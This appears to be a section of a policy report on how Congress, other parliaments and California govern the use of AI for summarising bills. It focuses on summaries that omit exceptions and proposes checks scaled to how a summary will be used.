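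### How far staff know the rules

Even a good rule would have trouble reaching the people who write summaries. Most of the staff The Washington Post interviewed did not know the existing rules, and a former senior House aide described his office's practice as "a free-for-all". People who break the rules can in theory lose their access to AI tools or their jobs, or even be fined or imprisoned, but nobody the Post asked could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Catching violations depends largely on staff reporting colleagues or themselves.

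Part of the confusion arises because each member of Congress decides how much AI their office uses, and some have banned it, as Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told Tews (2026) in *Can Congress Use AI?*. The chambers' IT departments avoid telling offices how to use the tools because they want members to set the limits. Wilson also said the departments had provided little training. The two chambers have different lists of approved products, since Claude is approved only in the House.

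The House has tried to make offices fill the gap. An office that wants Copilot is supposed to have a written AI policy first, though it isn't clear how many do. Wilson (2026) told appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the House's AI Center of Excellence had operated without dedicated staff or money, and asked for $1 million to set up a training office. Wilson's organisation runs such training and so has an interest in the matter, but the Post's interviews are consistent with the testimony.

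A rule about omissions would be harder to enforce than one about sharing data. If an aide pastes a constituent's address into a chatbot, an investigator can find the address, but an exemption missing from a summary leaves no such trace. Enforcement would therefore depend on a record of who checked the summary, how they checked it, and which version of the bill they checked it against.

### Two policies for individual offices

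Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, recently worked with her staff on a policy that goes further than the chamber's guidance as described publicly. According to the Post, it has four main parts:

- Staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" work, but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches or public remarks.
- They have to take AI training.
- They may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator.
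- The office holds unannounced spot checks.

The spot checks are the most promising part for catching omissions. They work like a small sampling plan if the inspector picks a summary at random and compares it with the bill, but they don't help with omissions if the inspector only looks for personal data in the chat history. The Post's account doesn't make clear which the inspector does. It is also unclear whether an internal bill summary counts as a "final product". Slotkin said she didn't want "absolute schlock showing up in my memos", which suggests that she cares about internal documents too, but a well-written summary can still omit an exemption.

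POPVOX Foundation's template for congressional offices, *Generative AI Use Policy*, bars AI from replacing human judgement on voting decisions and on final editorial decisions about public content. It makes individuals responsible for content that they "produce, use, and sign-off on". Its recommended uses include summarising public documents, but staff may not enter draft legislation that isn't yet public. An aide would therefore have to summarise the member's own unfinished bill by hand or use a system the office has cleared for that purpose.

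Staff should "always fact-check outputs" after using AI, because the tools can produce inaccurate references, incorrect citations and false information. These are all errors in what a summary contains, so an aide could follow the instruction and still approve a summary of the rental bill that omits the 14-night exemption. Adding this line would fix the problem: "Before relying on a summary of a bill, check the bill for exceptions, conditions and definitions that the summary leaves out." The wording is a suggestion that no legislature is known to use.

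### What other parliaments recommend

Officials from 23 parliaments discussed AI in Rome in May 2026, at a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) reports preliminary survey data showing that about 88 percent of parliaments use AI, and that much of this use is informal and undeclared. The officials concluded that bans tend to fail because staff who lack an approved tool will use whatever they have. They recommended supplying trusted tools with guidelines and training.

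In discussing AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, the officials at the meeting distinguished between promising human oversight in a policy and building it into the work. They wanted parliaments to decide before deployment who will supervise, how, and at what points. The distinction also fits bill summaries, where applying it would mean naming the person who compares the summary with the bill and setting aside time for them to do it before the vote.

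One parliament's experience also supports retesting. Its supplier switched off a model, so staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. If this happened to an office that had measured how often its tool leaves out exceptions, that measurement would not apply to the new model.

The UK Parliament has concentrated on evaluation. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) describes AI projects that end with the groups involved giving different accounts of how they went. Sarah Davies, the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, drafted eight questions for digital staff, users and a manager to agree on beforehand. They include what the problem is, whether it needs AI, and where the groups might misunderstand each other. None covers which errors would make the output unusable. A team testing bill summaries could add that question,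 since developers who measure whether the bill supports what a summary says might report success while the clerks who use the summaries keep finding missing exemptions.

The House of Lords is also trying out AI summaries of written evidence submitted to its committees, and Parliament has issued guidance to all staff groups on the risks of such uses. Parliament paused the full rollout of Copilot because the tool might show users privileged documents through old sharing links.

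Italy's Senate planned something much closer to an automatic bill summary service. IPU's *Document summarization for enhanced accessibility and comprehension* (2024) describes how a visitor to the Senate's website would ask for a summary of a bill and receive one directly from a model. The plan includes no step in which a person reviews the summary. The Senate would measure success by response time, user satisfaction, and the summaries' accuracy and relevance. Satisfaction is a poor guide to omissions, because a visitor who doesn't know that a summary left out an exemption has no reason to be dissatisfied. Visitors could ask follow-up questions, which would help those who already suspect that something is missing.

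### California's proposed limit on AI in lawmaking

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), two-thirds of each house would have to approve the amendment before it went to voters. Under the amendment, a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decisions in creating it.

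The amendment would not restrict AI summaries, and it would not completely ban the use of AI in drafting. Krell told NPR that AI can be "incredibly helpful" in research and in compiling, comparing and summarising laws.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected that such a rule needs precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom". Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced a human decision, which could be hard when legislators rely on summaries. Suppose a legislator votes against the rental bill because an AI summary made it seem to cover people who let a flat for ten nights a year. The legislator made the decision, but misunderstood the bill because of the summary. If a court counted this as replacement, it would have to ask what each legislator had read before each vote. If the court did not count it, the amendment would not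 cover one of the easiest ways for a model to influence a law.

Legal experts told NPR that legislators relied on other people's work long before AI. Staff draft much of the text, and lobbyists supply bills that members adopt with few changes. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought AI might reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, but warned that legislators who rely on it too much may stop thinking problems through.

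### The dispute over relying on AI summaries

CRS director Karen Donfried told the June hearing that the agency wants to keep a "highly skilled human in the loop", according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). She advised offices considering AI for constituents' questions to "go to CRS first", the Committee on House Administration records. Legis1 quotes her as saying that chatbots may give the fastest answer but CRS will give "the answer you can trust".

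Donfried also said that when an office needs something sooner than CRS can write it, analysts call the staffer, find out what the member urgently needs to know, and answer that part accurately. This approach is sensible for AI summaries too. A short summary of who must register, labelled as covering only that, is safer than a short summary of the whole bill that leaves out its exceptions.

The committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, sees more to gain. In his opening statement, published by the Committee on House Administration, he called Representative Self's summary tool "early proof" that AI can help members with oversight and legislative analysis. At under a dollar per bill, an office with a handful of policy staff can get an analysis of every introduced bill, which it could not otherwise afford. Other members were more cautious. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, warned against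 "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy.

Outside reformers think CRS is too slow. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a newsletter article published before the hearing, criticises procedures that deliver "authoritative" information long after it is out of date. American Governance Institute's *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026) urged the committee to press CRS for timelier analysis and more usable data. Like CRS, the newsletter article supports keeping a human in the loop for analytical products. It would let AI work more freely on finding aids, which help people locate material.

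Wilson criticizes CRS more sharply. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, had told appropriators that CRS could not tolerate a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson calls this "100 percent accuracy or nothing" and argues that no AI system can meet it, so expensive tools will go unused while thousands of bills have no summary. Newlen's standard would also allow a summary that has perfect citations but leaves out the bill's exceptions.

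The best argument for relying on AI summaries is that the alternative is often no summary. According to First Branch Forecast, the 1970 law that gave CRS its present role required it to summarise bills reaching the floor, so it summarises the thousands of others only as time allows. CRS produced 6,500 summaries in fiscal 2024 and 5,407 in fiscal 2025. An aide who finds no official summary may turn to a press release from the sponsor, who has reasons to leave things out. Human summaries omit exceptions too. One official summary gave a $250,000 cap on grants but not the exception to it. It would be unfair to reject AI summaries for a fault that people accept in official ones.

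This argument is persuasive for bills that nobody would otherwise look at. It is weaker when someone intends to act on the summary, because an aide with no summary at least knows they don't know what the bill does. Summary A of the rental bill would leave the same aide confident but wrong about small towns, spare rooms and occasional hosts.

A second reply is that AI summaries can lead many offices to make the same error. Suppose each reader has a one in three chance of missing an exemption. If aides in five offices read the bill independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 243, so somebody will probably raise it. If all five rely on the same AI summary, the chance is one in three, and their agreement looks like confirmation. The real difference is probably smaller, because human readers tend to miss the same obscure provisions and a chatbot may give five offices five different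 summaries. But with only three or four approved products in each chamber, some shared omissions seem likely. Researchers could test this inference by having each approved chatbot summarise the same 50 bills several times and counting how often the summaries omit the same exceptions.

An omission in an official summary also reaches many people, since everyone reads the same summary. But because the summary is public, anyone who spots a gap can point it out, and CRS can correct it for all readers. A chatbot's summary usually stays inside one office, so correcting it helps nobody else.

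Relying heavily on AI summaries could also weaken the skills needed to check them. Calo fears that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws, and officials at the IPU meeting worried about how junior staff will learn if AI takes over the tasks that used to train them. Summarising bills by hand is one way to learn where drafters put exceptions, so an office could have new staff write some summaries before they review any from a model.

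### The Library's request for its own platform

The Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million to build an AI platform for its own use, including the $1.6 million for CRS. Newlen told House appropriators that both the Library and Congress would fall behind without one, according to Bloomberg Government. Donfried told the June hearing that CRS is building a tool to manage the steps of writing a summary, and that it could use the money to train a model on legislative data, which "sets us up for then producing bill summaries".

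On a shared platform, CRS could store an element list for each bill alongside its summary, and every office could check its own summaries for omissions against the same list. Neither Newlen nor Donfried is reported to have mentioned this advantage. But a gap in the list would also reach every office, so CRS would need a way for users to report missing elements.

Wilson opposes buying custom models through multiyear contracts, because the commercial market moves faster and the models will be out of date on delivery. Wilson's testimony instead proposes a one-year fund of $650,000 for eight agencies, with $100,000 for CRS. Each agency would compare at least two products, and the staff who do the substantive work would lead the tests. This seems the better first step for bill summaries. Counting dropped exceptions in the comparison would help show whether training a model is the right remedy.

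Congress had not backed the larger plan by the summer. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* would give CRS $139.7 million, an increase of $3.6 million. The increase is more than the $1.6 million CRS wanted for AI, but the total doesn't show how much, if any, would go to AI. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* reports that the House bill mostly leaves out investments of this kind, including the Library's in-house model. The committee approved the bill 34 to 28 on 20 May, and as of July, Congressional Research Service (2026) listed no vote by either full chamber.

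### Matching the check to the use

Someone about to vote on a bill needs to check an AI summary more strictly than someone sorting a thousand bills, so the table sets out a check for each of four uses. Most of its content is inferred from the evidence on omissions. The last column shows which parts are inferences and which an institution already recommends or plans.

| Use | Check | Label | Link to the text | Who signs | Existing recommendation or inference |
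|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bills | Search the full texts for key terms and sample the bills set aside | "AI summary, not checked" | The bill and its version | One person responsible for the system | CRS plans to use AI to find floor-bound bills; the checks are inferred |
| Briefing a member | Read the relevant sections, then look for exceptions, conditions and definitions elsewhere | Which sections a person read | A section number on each statement | The aide who wrote the briefing | *Generative AI Use Policy* covers fact-checking and responsibility; the search for omissions is inferred |
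| Deciding a vote | Check every critical element against the bill and current law | Version, time of the check, open questions | Section numbers and a comparison with current law | The aide who did the check; the member answers for the vote | The same template reserves voting decisions for people; the rest is inferred |
| Publishing to constituents | The same, by someone who didn't write the summary, plus test cases | AI's role, the human check and what the summary omits | A link beside each statement | A named editor, on behalf of the office | The template reserves final editorial decisions for people; the rest is inferred |

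*Sorting bills.* A summary can omit several exceptions and still show that a bill is about short-term rentals. The danger is that it will leave out a provision unrelated to the bill's main subject, such as a rental rule in a long transport bill. Searching the full text for "rental" takes little time and would probably catch such a rule. The office should also check some of the bills the tool rejected, because nobody will otherwise look at them again. If the tool rejects 900 bills and a careful check of 100 random ones finds nothing relevant, up to about 27 of the 900 could still be relevant.

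The system that produces these summaries needs a named owner, though nobody needs to sign each summary. Officials at the IPU meeting observed that functions without a named owner "fall through the cracks".

*Briefing a member.* An aide preparing a ten-minute briefing can't make an element list for every bill. They can read the sections that affect the member's district or committee, search the rest for words such as "unless" and "means", and tell the member which parts they didn't read. If a summary says that rental operators must register, the member will probably ask who is exempt, and the aide should be able to answer from the bill. If the member decides to sponsor the bill or oppose it publicly, the briefing needs the fuller check because it has become the basis for a decision.

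When a member is deciding a vote, the argument that the alternative is no summary is weakest, because CRS summarizes nearly all floor bills. An aide can compare the AI summary with the official one and look up every difference. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the AI summary is complete, since the official summary covers only major points. By the earlier estimate, checking the summary of a 10,000-word bill with a new element list takes 2 hours 20 minutes. An office could do that in the day or so before a vote, but not for ten bills at once, so it would have to choose the bills on which the member's vote is in doubt.

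The gap is larger for amendments. CRS doesn't write the descriptions that the House Rules Committee publishes, and the Luna case showed that a sponsor's office may get one from a chatbot. If an aide then asks another chatbot to condense hundreds of these descriptions, it shortens text that has already been shortened and that nobody may have checked. Many amendments are only a few lines long, so it is better to read any that matter beside the law they change.

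*Publishing to constituents.* The person who checks a summary before it is published should try a few cases that constituents are likely to face, such as a host with one flat and a host with two. Constituents may act on the summary, for example by registering a flat or deciding that they don't have to, and they have the least help in finding what it leaves out.

The House committee that wrote the 2024 principles disclosed its use of AI in one of its own reports. According to a footnote quoted by FedScoop's Madison Alder, people wrote the early drafts, an AI tool helped with "editorial clarity and succinctness", and people did the later reviews. The footnote is candid about the process, but shortening a text can remove an exception, and the footnote doesn't state whether the reviewers checked for that. A more useful label for a bill summary would be: "We used AI to draft this summary of the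 bill as introduced. A member of staff checked it against the full text. It leaves out the exemptions for farms in section 9."

Software can help by marking the places where its output is uncertain. Charlotte Lee, who worked on the House's tool for comparing bills with current law, told a hearing that the tool prompted users to verify changes it could not compute, according to First Branch Forecast. The Library, by contrast, has held back a CRS tool for analysing bill text because it doesn't consider the tool "authoritative" enough for the public. A summary service could follow the House tool's example and show a prompt such as "Section 9 may contain an exemption. Check before relying on this." Such prompts would cover only the gaps the software detected, so they could not replace the human check before publication.
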